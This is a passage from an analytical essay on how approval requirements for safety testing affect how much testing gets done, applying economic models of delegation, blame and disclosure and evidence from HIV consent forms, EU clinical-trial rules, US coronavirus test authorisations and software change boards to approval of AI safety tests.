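Safety testing includes some work that can be specified in advance and some that can't. People can agree beforehand that a hacking test needs a sealed sandbox, so testers will probably be more careful if an approver checks the seal. But nobody knows beforehand which new attack will expose a fault, and testers have less reason to come up with new attacks if an approver often overrules their choices. This suggests that approvers should check a test's safety conditions closely but let testers choose what to test.

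The superior's attention also affects what subordinates reveal. Suppose a subordinate has information that would make the superior's investigation easier. The subordinate can expect βb if the superior becomes informed and eb otherwise, so sharing the information makes sense only when β is greater than e. A tester who has prepared thoroughly (high e) and expects little sympathy from the approver (low β) therefore does best to keep the proposal vague. This may be one reason approval can produce bland paperwork.

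Subordinates put in more effort when they have the final say, but their superiors lose control. Aghion and Tirole expect superiors to keep decisions that they already understand well or that could do serious damage elsewhere in the organisation, such as whether to run a test that might break into another company's systems. They also describe an intermediate arrangement in which the subordinate goes ahead without permission and the superior can stop the project later. Because stopping it involves some loss, the superior intervenes only when a lot is at stake, and the subordinate keeps more initiative than under prior approval. This arrangement works only if stopping late still prevents most of the harm.

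The model also assumes that the subordinate receives a fixed wage, with no performance pay. A bonus for finding serious faults could offset some of the lost initiative, though it might encourage testers to exaggerate the faults they find.

### Blame

People usually blame an approver for a test that goes wrong, but rarely for a danger that nobody found. Approvers may therefore weigh costs and benefits differently from the company, unlike in the cases described so far.

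Suppose a proposed test has a 1% chance of causing an accident that costs 1,000, and a 20% chance of finding a fault whose repair is worth 100. The test has an expected cost of 10 and an expected benefit of 20, so the company should run it. An approver who expects all the blame for an accident but only a tenth of the credit for a discovery will weigh 10 against 2 and refuse. The approver would need to expect at least half the credit to approve the test.

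Economists developed this argument about the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which must approve new medicines before companies can sell them. In 1960 a company applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative, in the United States. An FDA reviewer, Frances Kelsey, withheld approval while she looked into reports of nerve damage. The next year it emerged that the drug caused severe birth defects. *Deadly Overcaution*, a critique from the free-market Competitive Enterprise Institute, recounts that Kelsey received a presidential gold medal. She was right about the drug, but other reviewers also learned from her example that a refusal could make them heroes, which they could hardly expect from quickly approving a good drug.

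In 1962 Congress strengthened the FDA's powers. Peltzman (1973), an early economic study of the new law, notes that companies now had to prove that a drug was effective as well as safe. The law also removed the time limit on the FDA's decisions, which made it easier for a nervous official to delay them.

Milton and Rose Friedman brought the argument about blame to a wide audience in *Free to Choose* (1980). In a passage reprinted in *Quotations*, a collection of economists' views of the FDA, Milton Friedman calls the agency's behaviour "a consequence of its constitution" rather than an easily corrected mistake. If he was right, replacing timid officials with braver ones would not help for long, because the new officials would face the same rewards and punishments.

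*Why the FDA Has an Incentive to Delay*, from a website critical of the agency, adds a reason the bias lasts. If the FDA approves a harmful drug, the victims are identifiable and the mistake tends to get corrected, but if it blocks a good drug, nobody can say who would have lived, so the mistake can continue indefinitely. Both the website and the Competitive Enterprise Institute favour lighter regulation, and the argument does not establish how many good drugs the FDA has blocked.

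Viscusi and Zeckhauser (2015) argue in *Regulating Ambiguous Risks* that the FDA gives too much weight to harm it causes by acting compared with harm it allows by not acting, and that its desire to avoid blame makes this bias worse. Protecting approvers from blame may therefore correct only part of the bias.

The asymmetry may be stronger for safety tests than for drugs, because doctors abroad may use a rejected drug and publish the results, while a refused test produces no results. But a fault that the test would have caught may later cause visible harm, and a written record of the refusal would then be embarrassing. Approvers who know that the company keeps such records have more reason to approve a test, or at least to suggest a safer version.

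The bias reverses if the approver's job is to make sure enough testing happens, as at the Pentagon's testing office. Such an approver may even ask for more tests than are worth running.

### Unwelcome knowledge

A test can harm the company that runs it by finding a problem. If a developer must tell others what it learns, or faces liability only for dangers it knows about, it may prefer not to look. A developer can have this incentive without any approval requirement, but a lawyer who approves tests is well placed to act on it. The former Meta researchers described something similar when they accused company lawyers of removing questions with risky answers.

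The best-known result comes from *Quality Testing and Disclosure* (Matthews and Postlewaite, 1985), which concludes that "only if disclosure is mandatory will a seller not test and disclose". In the model, testing is free. If disclosure is voluntary, buyers suspect that a silent seller has tested the product and is hiding a bad result, so the seller does better to test and publish. If the law requires sellers to disclose what they know, buyers infer from silence that the seller hasn't tested, so the seller can skip testing without buyers suspecting a hidden bad result.

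Polinsky and Shavell (2010), in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, extend the idea to firms that must pay to test. To illustrate their reasoning with invented numbers, suppose a product is equally likely to be harmless or harmful. The firm earns 25 if customers know the product is harmless, 9 if they know it is harmful, and 16 if they know nobody has tested it.

With mandatory disclosure, a firm that tests earns 25 or 9, an average of 17. A firm that doesn't test earns 16, so the test is worth only 1. With voluntary disclosure, a firm with a bad result keeps quiet, and customers can't distinguish it from a firm that never tested. Suppose any silent firm earns 12. A firm that tests then earns 25 or 12, an average of 18.5, which is 6.5 more than it would earn without testing. If the test costs 3, the firm will run it only when disclosure is voluntary.

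A duty to disclose test results lowers the value of testing to a firm, because the firm can no longer hide a bad result and no longer looks suspicious if it never tested. *Quality Disclosure and Certification* (Dranove and Jin, 2010) gives the example of a drug company that might limit its studies of side effects if it had to disclose all the findings.

More testing is not necessarily better for the public. Under voluntary disclosure, firms tell customers about good results and hide bad ones, and Polinsky and Shavell find that either voluntary or mandatory disclosure can leave society better off. Shavell (1994), in *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale*, went further and concluded that letting people stay silent gives them too much reason to gather information before a sale. A seller may pay for an inspection only in the hope of getting a better price, which doesn't make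 anyone safer.

#### Sellers who already suspect a fault

Shavell assumed that buyer and seller start with the same information. Bar-Gill and Porat (2017), in *Disclosure Rules in Contract Law*, drop that assumption. They imagine a seller who has lived in a house for ten years and suspects there is water under the foundations. A survey would tell a buyer whether the house needs repairs. A duty to disclose the survey deters the sellers who most need to investigate, because a seller with strong suspicions may skip it and hope to pass for the owner of a sound house. Owners of sound houses, meanwhile, commission surveys they don't really need to show buyers that nothing is wrong.

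This probably fits an AI developer better than a model in which everyone starts out equally ignorant. Staff who have watched an AI system for months will often suspect a problem before they propose a formal test, and the proposal puts their suspicion in writing.

Bar-Gill and Porat also consider a rule that requires disclosure only after the sale. This rule gives sellers more reason to investigate than disclosure before the sale would, because bad news can no longer lower the price. The buyer still learns what needs repair. Delaying publication of AI test results could similarly protect a product launch, but it would do little for a developer that mainly fears a lawsuit.

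#### How liability changes the result

Liability rules can cancel this effect. Under strict liability, a firm pays for the harm its product causes, however careful it was. In Polinsky and Shavell's model, customers then expect full compensation and don't need to know the risk, so a duty to disclose doesn't affect testing. The firm still gains from testing because it can set its price to match the compensation it expects to pay. If firms are liable only for careless manufacture, they take enough care to avoid paying, and a duty to disclose still discourages testing.

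In these models, firms choose how carefully to make the product before they test it, so testing never helps them make it safer. AI developers can often fix the problems they find, which gives them a further reason to test if they would otherwise have to pay for the harm.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a model has a 10% chance of containing a fault that would cause 100 in damage. A test costs 3 and a repair costs 20. Under strict liability, a developer expects to pay 10 if it doesn't test. If it tests, it expects to pay 3 for the test and an average of 2 for repairs, so it runs the test. If the developer is liable only for faults it knew about, not testing costs it nothing and testing still costs 5, so it has a financial reason not to test. That reason disappears if courts also hold developers responsible for faults they should have found.

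A government could also require the tests. Polinsky and Shavell point out that if it could perfectly control how much firms investigate, a duty to disclose would not reduce testing. In practice, regulators know too little to require every useful test. US rules require bicycle makers to test their brakes for a 150-pound rider but not a heavier one, and require mattress makers to test resistance to flames but not whether the smoke is toxic. A compulsory AI evaluation could leave similar gaps and would do little to encourage tests that aren't required.

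### How approval can add useful tests

Approval can also filter out poor tests, which matters most when computing power or staff time is scarce. Suppose researchers propose 20 tests a month, the company would learn something useful from 12 of them, and it can run only ten. If it picks ten at random, it will run six useful tests on average. A competent approver could pick ten useful ones, but an approver who cannot tell good tests from bad would do no better than random selection. If the approval process discouraged researchers so much that they proposed only five useful tests, the company would run fewer useful tests than if it had required no approval and picked at random.

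Refusing to approve a dangerous test can lead to more testing over the year if it prevents an accident, because one accident may halt a whole programme, as happened at Anthropic in July.

Requiring approval may also make researchers more willing to run tests. Suppose a test is worth 3 units to a researcher's career but has a 5% chance of causing an accident for which the researcher would suffer 100 units of blame. The expected blame is 5, so the researcher doesn't propose the test. If an approver takes half the blame, the researcher's expected blame falls to 2.5 and the test becomes worth proposing. But the approver now bears the other half and may hesitate instead. The arrangement works best if the approver has more protection than the researcher, or also gets credit for what the test finds. A legal authorisation that removes the tester's liability, such as the one the UK has planned for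 tests that might create illegal images, avoids moving the risk to somebody else.

Approval can also give a team access to resources. Suppose a team needs 20 days of staff time to build a secure environment and run one test in it, but could use a shared one with permission. If the application takes 6 days and the test takes 2, K falls from 20 to 8. With h at 0.04, the best interval between tests shortens from about 32 days to 20.

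#### Standards that stay put

Release gates raise the separate question of how much evidence the approver should ask for. *Research and the Approval Process* (Henry and Ottaviani, 2019) models a company that pays for research to persuade an evaluator to approve its product. Both see the results as they arrive and update their estimate of the chance that the product is good. The company continues until the estimate is high enough for approval or so low that further research isn't worth the money.

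If the evaluator can always ask for more evidence, it sets a high standard, because the company pays for the testing. The company expects testing to be long and expensive, so it gives up sooner when early results are disappointing. If the evaluator instead commits to a standard in advance, its best choice is a lower one. The company then continues testing for longer after bad results, and both are better off.

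Henry and Ottaviani model the approval of a product after research, not permission to start a test. Their result is therefore more relevant to decisions such as OpenAI's in August to hold back a large training run until smaller tests had produced evidence of good behaviour. It suggests that developers will run more tests for such a decision if the approver says in advance how much evidence is enough.

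An evaluator who also counts the cost of the research may want a stricter standard, to discourage companies from endlessly testing unpromising drugs on patients. A developer could likewise discourage teams from repeatedly evaluating a weak model in the hope that it will pass, but it would have to avoid discouraging tests that might reveal a new danger.

Approvers can also improve the tests themselves. DeMarzo, Kremer and Skrzypacz (2019), in *Test Design and Minimum Standards*, consider sellers who choose which test to take and whether to reveal the result. A test sometimes produces no usable result, so a seller who fails can pretend that the test produced none. In the model, sellers tend to choose pass-or-fail tests that are too easy to pass. A regulator who sets a minimum standard makes a pass more informative. If testing costs vary between sellers, the higher standard also leads fewer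 of them to take the test, so buyers can learn more from fewer tests.

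## Before-and-after studies of medical tests and clinical trials

Medical researchers have counted tests before and after an approval rule changed, but AI developers have published no such counts. San Francisco's public hospitals stopped asking patients to sign a form before an HIV test. The European Union began requiring authorisation for drug trials in every member state, and the United States let laboratories start testing for the coronavirus before a regulator had approved their tests.

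A case report describes events under one set of rules, so the reader has to guess what would have happened under another. If a rule changes on a known date while the staff and equipment stay much the same, the earlier period provides an estimate of what would have happened without the change. Comparison with a similar place that kept the old rule improves that estimate.

A before-and-after comparison can mislead if the number of tests was already changing. Suppose a clinic runs 100 tests a month, and the number is growing by two each month. It abolishes a form, and a year later it runs 130. Comparing the two figures suggests that the change added 30 tests a month, but 24 of them would have happened anyway. Researchers can allow for this with an interrupted time series, in which they extend the earlier trend and measure how far the later figures depart from it.

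Before-and-after studies cannot separate the effects of two changes that took effect on the same day. People may also rush to act before an expected rule takes effect, which makes the earlier period unusually busy. If researchers move their work abroad or switch to a kind of study that the rule doesn't cover, the count falls even though the work continues.

### HIV tests in San Francisco

Until May 2006, doctors in San Francisco's public medical system had to fill in a separate laboratory form and have the patient sign a consent form before testing for HIV. The laboratory rejected samples with incomplete paperwork. The city's health department then withdrew the consent forms and added the HIV test to the ordinary laboratory form. Doctors still needed the patient's consent and had to note it in the medical record.

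*Association Between Rates of HIV Testing and Elimination of Written Consents in San Francisco* (Zetola, Klausner and colleagues, 2007) compared testing rates after written consent was eliminated with the trend from December 2003 to April 2006. By December 2006, the rate was 4.5 tests per 1,000 patient visits above that trend (95% confidence interval 3.2 to 5.8), or about a third more than expected. The rate rose from 13.5 tests per 1,000 visits in June 2006 to 17.9 in December, but this rise does not measure the effect of the change because both figures come from after it. Positive results rose from an average of 20.6 a month to 30.6.

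In a follow-up that ran to June 2007, *Simplifying Consent for HIV Testing Is Associated with an Increase in HIV Testing*, Zetola, Grijalva and colleagues (2008) found the rate 44% higher than predicted. New positive results rose from 8.9 to 14.9 a month. HIV testing did not rise significantly at another large San Francisco hospital, which had not changed its policy, so citywide publicity is an unlikely explanation. This comparison is rough, because the researchers had no count of that hospital's patient visits and used laboratory requests instead. Doctors in the public system also did not order more of other common blood tests.

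The follow-up's raw counts seem inconsistent with its main result. There were 16,919 tests in the 40 months before the change and 3,791 afterwards. If the later count covers all 13 months, testing fell from about 423 tests a month to 292. However, the counts also include 109 positive results after the change, which would take only about seven months to accumulate at 14.9 a month. The later counts may therefore cover a shorter period than the paper states, and the rise itself is more credible than its exact size.

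#### Which part of the paperwork mattered

Before the change, the laboratory rejected 814 samples, about 20 a month, because consent papers were missing. Afterwards it rejected none for that reason. The doctors who sent the rejected samples were willing to test, so this part of the effect was on their ability to test.

Doctors or patients also seem to have become more willing to test. Zetola and colleagues counted the tests that doctors ordered, including rejected samples that nobody replaced within about a month. Accepting those samples would produce more results but not more orders, so the increase in orders must mean that doctors proposed the test more often or patients agreed to it more often. As one would expect if paperwork had been the obstacle, the increase was larger among men and uninsured patients, whose samples the laboratory had been more likely to reject for missing papers.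 But the hospitals were already testing nearly all women in prenatal care by May 2006, which left less room for an increase among women.

The study cannot show how much of the increase was due to ending the signature requirement. The separate laboratory form disappeared at the same time, and California Healthline's *San Francisco Modifies HIV-Testing Policies* reports that the city also stopped requiring counselling before a test. For a doctor with a short appointment, dropping the counselling may have mattered more than dropping the form. The hospitals also introduced same-day HIV tests in February 2007. But the upward trend remained when the researchers excluded the emergency department and the urgent care clinic, where same-day testing had made new screening possible.

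A patient's consent is only partly like an executive's signature, because patients decide what happens to their own bodies, while an executive decides for a company about risks that may fall on outsiders. For the doctor, though, the form added work to every request for a test, as in the fixed-cost model. San Francisco removed much of that work but kept the need for permission, since patients could still refuse. Its experience therefore supports simpler paperwork but provides very little evidence about abolishing approval.

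Researchers could also study consent forms by comparing American states, but a comparison at a single point in time would be weaker evidence. *Implementing Routine HIV Testing* (Wolf, Donoghoe and Lane, 2007) found that most states had requirements inconsistent with the federal advice of September 2006 to make testing routine, and that states which had recently amended their laws had not eased them. States also differ in how common HIV is and how much they spend on testing, so a gap in testing rates could have many causes. Tracking testing rates over time, both in states that later dropped the form and in states that kept it, would avoid much of this problem.

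### Europe's Clinical Trials Directive

In 2001 the European Union adopted the Clinical Trials Directive, which member states were supposed to apply from May 2004. It covered trials that test in people whether a medicine works and is safe. According to Hartmann and Hartmann-Vareilles (2006), in *The Clinical Trials Directive*, the organisation running a trial had to obtain an ethical review and authorisation from a national regulator before enrolling anyone. It also had to meet standards for making the drug and conducting the trial, and report changes and final results to the authorities.

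The requirement for permission was new in some countries. Germany had previously only required researchers to notify the authorities of a trial, and the UK had exempted trials on healthy volunteers even from notification. A trial in four countries now needed approval from a regulator and an ethics committee in each. The time limit for authorisation was generally 60 days.

In July 2012 the European Commission proposed to replace the directive. Its *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2012) reported that applications had fallen by 25% from 2007 to 2011 and that the average delay in launching a trial had risen by 90%, to 152 days. Companies needed about twice as many staff to handle authorisation. Administrative costs had risen by 98% for non-commercial sponsors, which are mostly universities, foundations and charities, and companies' insurance fees had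 risen by 800%. The Commission concluded that the directive had contributed to the fall in trials, but warned against blaming it alone.

#### A fall that started in 2007

The 25% fall is measured from 2007, three years after the directive took effect. Hartmann (2012), in *Impact assessment of the European Clinical Trials Directive*, notes that the number of trials had risen from 3,969 in 2005 to 5,028 in 2007. A 25% fall from that peak leaves about 3,770 trials, only 5% below the 2005 figure. The early totals may be too low, since the EU's database was new and France and the Netherlands applied the directive two years late. But the Commission had no EU-wide figures from before May 2004, so its 25% figure does not compare trial numbers before and after the directive.

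Hartmann avoided this problem by collecting figures from the regulators of six large countries for 2001 to 2009. The last two columns give the average number of non-commercial applications per year in the three years before and the three years after each country applied the directive.

| Country | Average yearly change in all applications, 2001–2009 | Non-commercial, before | Non-commercial, after |
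|---|---|---|---|
| Italy | +5.0% | 153 | 260 |
| Spain | +2.5% | 130 | 104 |
| Netherlands | −1.9% | 292 | 246 |
| Germany | −2.3% | no firm figure | no firm figure |
| France | −3.0% | 310 | 247 |
| UK | −5.3% | 592 | 256 |

These countries did not all move in roughly the same direction, which suggests that approval was not the only factor. Italy waived fees for academic researchers and funded independent trials through a 5% levy on drug companies' promotional budgets. Then in 2009 it set minimum insurance requirements, and many institutions limited the number of trials their staff could start. The number of non-commercial trials fell that year after eight years of growth. Money and insurance may therefore matter as much as approval.

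The UK's academic trials fell by more than half, but the directive cannot explain all of that fall either. The decline had begun by 2003, before the directive applied, and local parts of the National Health Service were adding their own approval requirements. In Germany, researchers hurried to notify trials in the spring and early summer of 2004, before authorisation became compulsory that August. Some of those trials would otherwise have been counted in the following months, so the figures exaggerate the later fall.

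The clearest null result comes from Denmark. In *Effect of European Clinical Trials Directive on academic drug trials in Denmark*, Berendt, Håkansson and colleagues (2007) examined the Danish regulator's records from 1993 onward. Their summary, *Effect of the GCP Directive on academic drug trials* (2008), reports that the number of trials declined steadily over the whole period and that they found no association with the directive. Someone who looked only at the years on either side of 2004 could easily have attributed the decline to the directive, although it had been under way for a decade. The researchers presume that academic trials held up because Danish university hospitals had units to help with the required standards. They did not test this, but it fits with Italy's experience that support for applicants can offset the burden of applying.

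#### Where the delay came from

Most of the Commission's cost figures come from *Impact on Clinical Research of European Legislation* (2009), a European Forum for Good Clinical Practice survey that compared 2003 with 2007. Some are less reliable than they look. Only 20 companies gave insurance costs for both years, and their average rose from €103,390 to €489,035, an increase of 373%. The researchers got the figure of about 800% by weighting the answers to represent the whole industry. Neither increase was statistically significant, although far more companies reported a rise than a fall. The doubling of staff was not statistically significant either.

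The survey found that regulators became faster after the directive, and by 2007 took an average of 49 days to decide on an application, within the 60-day limit. Yet companies were taking much longer to get from a finished research plan to the first patient.

According to the European Commission's *Impact assessment report on the revision of the "Clinical Trials Directive"* (2012), each country assessed a trial separately and asked its own questions. If one country demanded a change to the research plan, the applicant had to amend its applications in the others, including countries that had already approved the trial. One trial with 280 sites required 100,000 copied pages. An AI developer that measured only how long approvers took to reply could miss delays from similar work if its testers spent most of their time preparing requests or reconciling the demands of security and legal teams.

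The survey also asked non-commercial sponsors how many drug trials they had run. The 79 that could answer for both years reported 3,625 approved trials in 2003 and 3,309 in 2007, a fall of 9% that could easily be chance. Sponsors with the most trials in 2003 tended to report fewer in 2007, while those with the fewest tended to report more. The rules may have hit large research programmes hardest, but the same pattern would appear without the rules, because an organisation that has had an unusually busy year will usually have a quieter one later.

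#### Trials that moved and trials that disappeared

In its impact assessment, the Commission considered other reasons for the decline. It found no sign that drug companies were doing less research overall, and judged that cuts in public funding since 2010 had come too late to affect its figures. It accepted that salaries had risen and that narrower definitions of disease made patients harder to recruit, but argued that the directive made both problems worse. For example, a trial that has to recruit in several countries also needs several sets of approvals. The Commission was arguing for its own proposal, and Prescrire (2013), a French drug bulletin, objected that it had to consider the worldwide context.

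Hartmann reports that trial applications were growing by about 7% a year in the United States, 8% in Canada, and 30% or more in China and South Korea, which rules out a global slump. Companies may have gone to Asia to escape European paperwork, but emerging economies also offered lower costs and large numbers of patients. When a company moves a trial from Belgium to India, Belgium loses the trial, but the medicine is still tested.

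Universities usually can't move a trial abroad. The European Commission concluded that if the obstacles are too high, their trials don't take place. Academic trials are therefore a better guide than commercial ones to how much testing was lost rather than moved. *Clinical research in Finland in 2002 and 2007* reports that drug trials without a commercial sponsor fell from about 90 in 2002 to 40 in 2010, but it has no comparison group, so it can't show how much of the fall the EU Clinical Trials Directive caused.

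Some researchers changed the kind of study they ran. According to *Activation of Investigator-Initiated Clinical Trials with a Pharmaceutical for Cancer Patients*, the number of trials by German-speaking childhood cancer specialists to improve existing treatments fell from 33 in 2002 to two in 2017, while the number of their clinical registries rose from one to 28. A registry records how patients fare without assigning them a treatment, so it does not count as a clinical trial under the directive, but it gives weaker evidence about which treatment works better. These doctors were still interested in studying childhood cancer but had moved to a method that needed less permission, much as Cayce Savage at Meta turned to public app reviews when she could not interview children. The shift is hard to see in the total number of German applications, because the vast majority are for commercial trials.

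Counts of applications do not distinguish academic teams that were unable to run a trial because they could not afford insurance from teams that could afford it but had become unwilling to spend a year on forms for a small study. Italy's growth after it provided money suggests that inability to run trials was a large part of the problem, at least there.

Of the permissions in this medical evidence, trial authorisation most resembles approval for a dangerous AI test, because in both cases the approver protects people the experiment could hurt. But a regulator is outside the organisation and gains little from the results, while an executive approving an AI test may want them. The directive also applied much the same obligations to trials with very different risks. The Commission's example is a trial comparing two approved medicines, where each patient would have received one or the other anyway.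 Treating that trial like the first human trial of a new drug is similar to requiring the same approval for the romance-scam conversation as for an attack on a sandbox.

#### The replacement regulation

The Commission's 2012 plan kept prior approval, but applicants would send one file through a single EU portal, and the countries involved would assess most of it together. If the authorities missed a deadline, approval would be automatic. The final regulation, which has applied since January 2022, also has a category for "low intervention" trials, which Applied Clinical Trials describes as those using approved drugs in standard ways with minimal-risk procedures.

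The 2022 change should be easier to study than the 2004 one because the EU database holds many years of earlier counts. Simply comparing 2021 with 2023 would still be unreliable. The pandemic had disrupted ordinary research, and the Commission planned to run the old and new rules side by side for three years, letting researchers choose between them for part of that time. Some academics are still dissatisfied, and a recent paper, *Academic treatment optimization studies in oncology and internal medicine*, proposes EU rules better adapted to the risk of each study and the burden on researchers. Its main example of lost trials, the German childhood cancer studies, ends in 2017, so it shows why Europe wanted a new system but not how well the new one works.

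### Coronavirus tests in the United States

On 4 February 2020 the US health secretary allowed the FDA, which also regulates medical tests, to issue emergency use authorisations for coronavirus tests. These authorisations let people use an unapproved medical product on weaker evidence than the FDA normally requires. A laboratory that had developed its own test needed an authorisation before using the test on patients.

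The FDA authorised the first test, from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), that same day, one day after receiving the complete application. Within a week, public health laboratories reported that the test didn't work properly. An FDA official later traced the fault to contamination during manufacturing. By 21 February only seven of these laboratories were using the test, and the FDA authorised no other test until 29 February, according to *FDA Repeatedly Adapted Emergency Use Authorization Policies* (2022), a review by the health department's internal watchdog, the HHS Office of Inspector General.

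The approval rule made the contamination of the CDC's test more harmful, though it didn't cause it, because laboratories could not simply switch to a test of their own. Many didn't know that they could apply for authorisation, so for them the rule worked like a ban. Others wanted to apply but could not get the virus samples they needed to show that their tests worked. In the inspector general's survey, 173 of the 226 developers who had tried to get such material reported at least some difficulty.

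Researchers on the Seattle Flu Study were already collecting nasal swabs from people with respiratory symptoms. On 25 February they began testing the swabs for the coronavirus without government approval, The New York Times reported that March. They soon found an infected local teenager who had not recently travelled. The researchers were willing and equipped to continue, but officials told them to stop because the laboratory was not certified to give results to patients and the participants had agreed to take part in a study of flu.

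#### Testing first and applying later

On 29 February the FDA let qualified laboratories start using a test once they had checked that it worked and notified the agency. They then had 15 business days to submit a full application. Seven laboratories gave notice within a week, 65 had done so by late March, and 245 by 11 May.

Part of this apparently large effect may be due to changes other than the policy. On the same day, the FDA announced that it would accept evidence from fewer patient samples and more artificial ones, made by adding inactivated virus to human specimens. Patient samples became easier to get from mid-March, and demand for tests was growing very fast. Many laboratories would probably have joined in during March under the old rule too, though more slowly.

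Much of the new supply of tests did not depend on the policy. Manufacturers working under the CDC's existing authorisation released more than 1 million tests in the first week of March and more than 10 million in the third week. The number of laboratories that gave notice therefore measures how many used the policy, not how much testing it added.

On 16 March the FDA offered a similar freedom to commercial manufacturers of tests for current infection, but most still applied for authorisation before distributing their tests. One developer that went ahead without it found that insurers would not pay for an unauthorised test. Authorisation also brought some protection from lawsuits. For these companies, approval was worth having even when it was optional. A researcher may likewise welcome an approver who shares the blame for an accident.

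#### The quality of the tests

Of the first seven laboratories to use the February policy, one withdrew its test because of contamination, and three others had problems with how they had designed or checked their tests. The FDA later found such problems in 82 of the 125 applications it examined for laboratory-developed tests of current infection. Weeks or months could pass before the FDA reviewed a test already in use, so some patients may have received wrong results in the meantime.

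These figures do not show that being allowed to start early made laboratories careless. The HHS Office of Inspector General gives no comparable rate for developers who waited for approval, and one lead FDA reviewer estimated that 80% of all submissions needed revision, although some were only missing data. Faults were probably common in both groups, but prior approval gave the FDA a chance to find them before a patient relied on the result. However, infections were also being missed because the country had hardly any working tests, and the inspector general does not estimate whether faulty tests or the shortage did more harm.

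The FDA went further with antibody tests, which look for signs of a past infection. From 16 March a developer could sell one without ever applying for authorisation, provided it had checked the test, notified the FDA and supplied the right information to users. By the end of April, 164 commercial antibody tests were on the market. Some performed badly, and others came with false claims that they could diagnose a current infection or had FDA approval. When government laboratories evaluated antibody tests whose makers had sought authorisation, two-thirds of the applications lacked adequate performance data. FDA officials later called the policy "flawed".

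In May the FDA required commercial makers to apply within ten business days of putting an antibody test on sale, but let them keep selling it while they waited for a decision. By November it had removed 167 antibody tests from its list of tests allowed on the market. The contrast with the February policy suggests that a deadline for later review is useful, but the antibody makers were a different group selling a different product. Hospital trials that compare two ways of approving the same work are better evidence on that point.

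#### Changing requirements

The FDA issued templates for applications. By the end of May it had revised one of them six times, cutting it from 30 pages to nine. Developers generally found the templates useful, but 65% of survey respondents had at least some difficulty adapting to changing requirements. A laboratory could check its test with artificial samples, as the template recommended, and learn months later that the FDA now wanted results from real patients. In Henry and Ottaviani's model, such changes lead applicants to give up sooner.

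Experience with the FDA seems to have helped developers get coronavirus tests authorised. Of the 22 developers who had been through both an emergency authorisation and an ordinary device approval, 20 got their first coronavirus test authorised, compared with 64 of the 159 with no experience. The experienced developers may also have had better laboratories and more money. The 237 developers who answered the survey are not a representative sample, so these figures describe only them. GAO later recommended that the FDA define its policy on when it will let developers use tests without authorisation, according to MedTech Dive. That would give laboratories a clearer idea of what is allowed in the next emergency.

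The FDA's concern differed from that of most people who approve AI tests. Running a coronavirus test on a swab is not very dangerous, and the FDA wanted to know whether the result was right. A security manager who approves an attack on a sandbox is mainly worried about what happens during the attack. An inaccurate coronavirus test is more like an evaluation that wrongly makes a model look safe. If an evaluation is harmless to run, a developer could let its staff start at once but require someone to check the method before anyone relies on the result to release a model.

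## Statistics on software changes, environmental audits and financial controls

Surveys of software teams give some idea of how much getting approval slows people down. Records of environmental audits and financial controls mostly concern a different deterrent, fear of what a test will find. For example, a factory manager doesn't need permission to inspect the factory's pipes but may fear the result. None of these data come from AI safety tests, but they cover hundreds or thousands of organisations, whereas the accounts from Meta and OpenAI each cover one.

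### Approval of software changes

Software teams often need permission from outside the team to change a running program, such as a bank's payment system. The approver may be a senior manager or a change advisory board, a group that reviews proposed changes. DORA, a research programme now part of Google Cloud, has studied how such practices relate to a team's performance.

*Accelerate* (2018), a book by Nicole Forsgren, Jez Humble and Gene Kim, drew on the programme's early surveys. According to a passage from the book quoted in Team Topologies' *When DORA metrics meet governance in banking*, teams that needed outside approval released changes less often, took longer to get finished code into use and recovered more slowly from failures. The share of their changes that failed was no lower. Teams that relied on peer review, in which a colleague checks the change, or had no approval process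 performed better. Requiring approval only for high-risk changes was not correlated with performance.

The next year's survey, DORA's *Accelerate State of DevOps 2019*, had almost 1,000 respondents. DORA sorted their teams into four groups by how often they released changes, how long a change took to reach users, how quickly they recovered from failures and what share of their changes failed. The lowest-performing group, 12% of the total, typically released changes once every one to six months and had a median failure rate between 46% and 60%. The median was 15% or less in each of the other groups.

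Respondents whose organisations required formal outside approval were 2.6 times as likely to be in the lowest-performing group. If half of all respondents worked under such a rule (an invented figure), about 17% of them would be in that group, compared with 7% of the rest, so most teams that needed outside approval would still be doing reasonably well.

DORA found no evidence that formal approval went with fewer failures. It did find support for a chain of effects in which more approvals slow a team down, the team saves up its changes into larger and rarer releases, and those releases are riskier. The fixed-cost model predicts a similar shift to fewer, larger tests. (One sentence in the report describes earlier research as linking heavy approval to lower failure rates. It contradicts the surrounding text and is probably a slip.)

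Instead of a change advisory board, DORA recommends that somebody else on the team approve every change, with automated checks to catch mistakes and, for example, block changes that would raise costs above a set limit. Its findings therefore bear mainly on who should approve changes rather than whether changes need approval. A clear process also seems to matter, since respondents who understood how to get a change approved were 1.8 times as likely to be in the top group.

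#### Why the correlations are weak evidence

A bad release record can lead to approval requirements as easily as it can result from them. DORA itself observes that organisations often respond to failed releases by adding approvals. A team that broke the payment system twice last year may now have to seek a board's approval every week. A survey taken at one point in time would show that the team was struggling and had heavy approval requirements, but not which came first.

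Organisation size may also explain part of the link between approval boards and poor performance. Organisations with more than 5,000 employees performed worse in the 2019 survey, which DORA attributes partly to heavy controls and partly to systems whose parts depend closely on one another. If large organisations have both more boards and more of these systems, a comparison of organisations with and without boards will overstate the harm the boards do.

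The measures also overlap, because the time a change takes to reach users includes any time spent waiting for approval. A slow board therefore makes a team count as a lower performer almost by definition. The delay is a real drawback, but it does not show that approval made the team's work worse.

All the answers are self-reported. In DORA's *Survey Questions*, respondents rate their agreement with statements such as "All significant changes must be approved by a senior manager", then estimate how often they release and what percentage of changes fail. Respondents frustrated with the board may exaggerate both its interference and the delays. DORA recruited respondents through email lists, social media and word of mouth, so its stated 3% margin of error, which assumes a random sample, is too low. In its statistical model, the link between change approval and performance was significant only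 at the 5% level, while most of the other links were significant at the 0.1% level.

The 2019 survey also asked about disaster recovery tests, which resemble red-teaming more closely than software releases do. In these tests, staff switch off equipment or degrade a network to see whether the service survives. Only 40% of respondents ran them on their live infrastructure at least once a year. Low performers were about half as likely as the top group to test whether an application could switch to a backup (25% against 49%), but somewhat more likely to run simulations that disrupted live systems (18% against 13%). DORA did not break these figures down by type of approval. Doing so would have come much closer to showing whether approval discourages testing.

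#### Records from British financial firms

For *Implementing technology change*, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates financial firms in the UK, analysed company records of more than a million software and equipment changes from 2019. The average firm made 35,000 changes, which implies a sample of only about 30 firms.

Change advisory boards approved over 90% of the major changes they reviewed, and some rejected none all year. Major changes still caused an incident 3.8% of the time, compared with 1.6% for all changes. The FCA questions whether the boards give much assurance and suggests that many coordinate changes more than they judge whether each one is safe.

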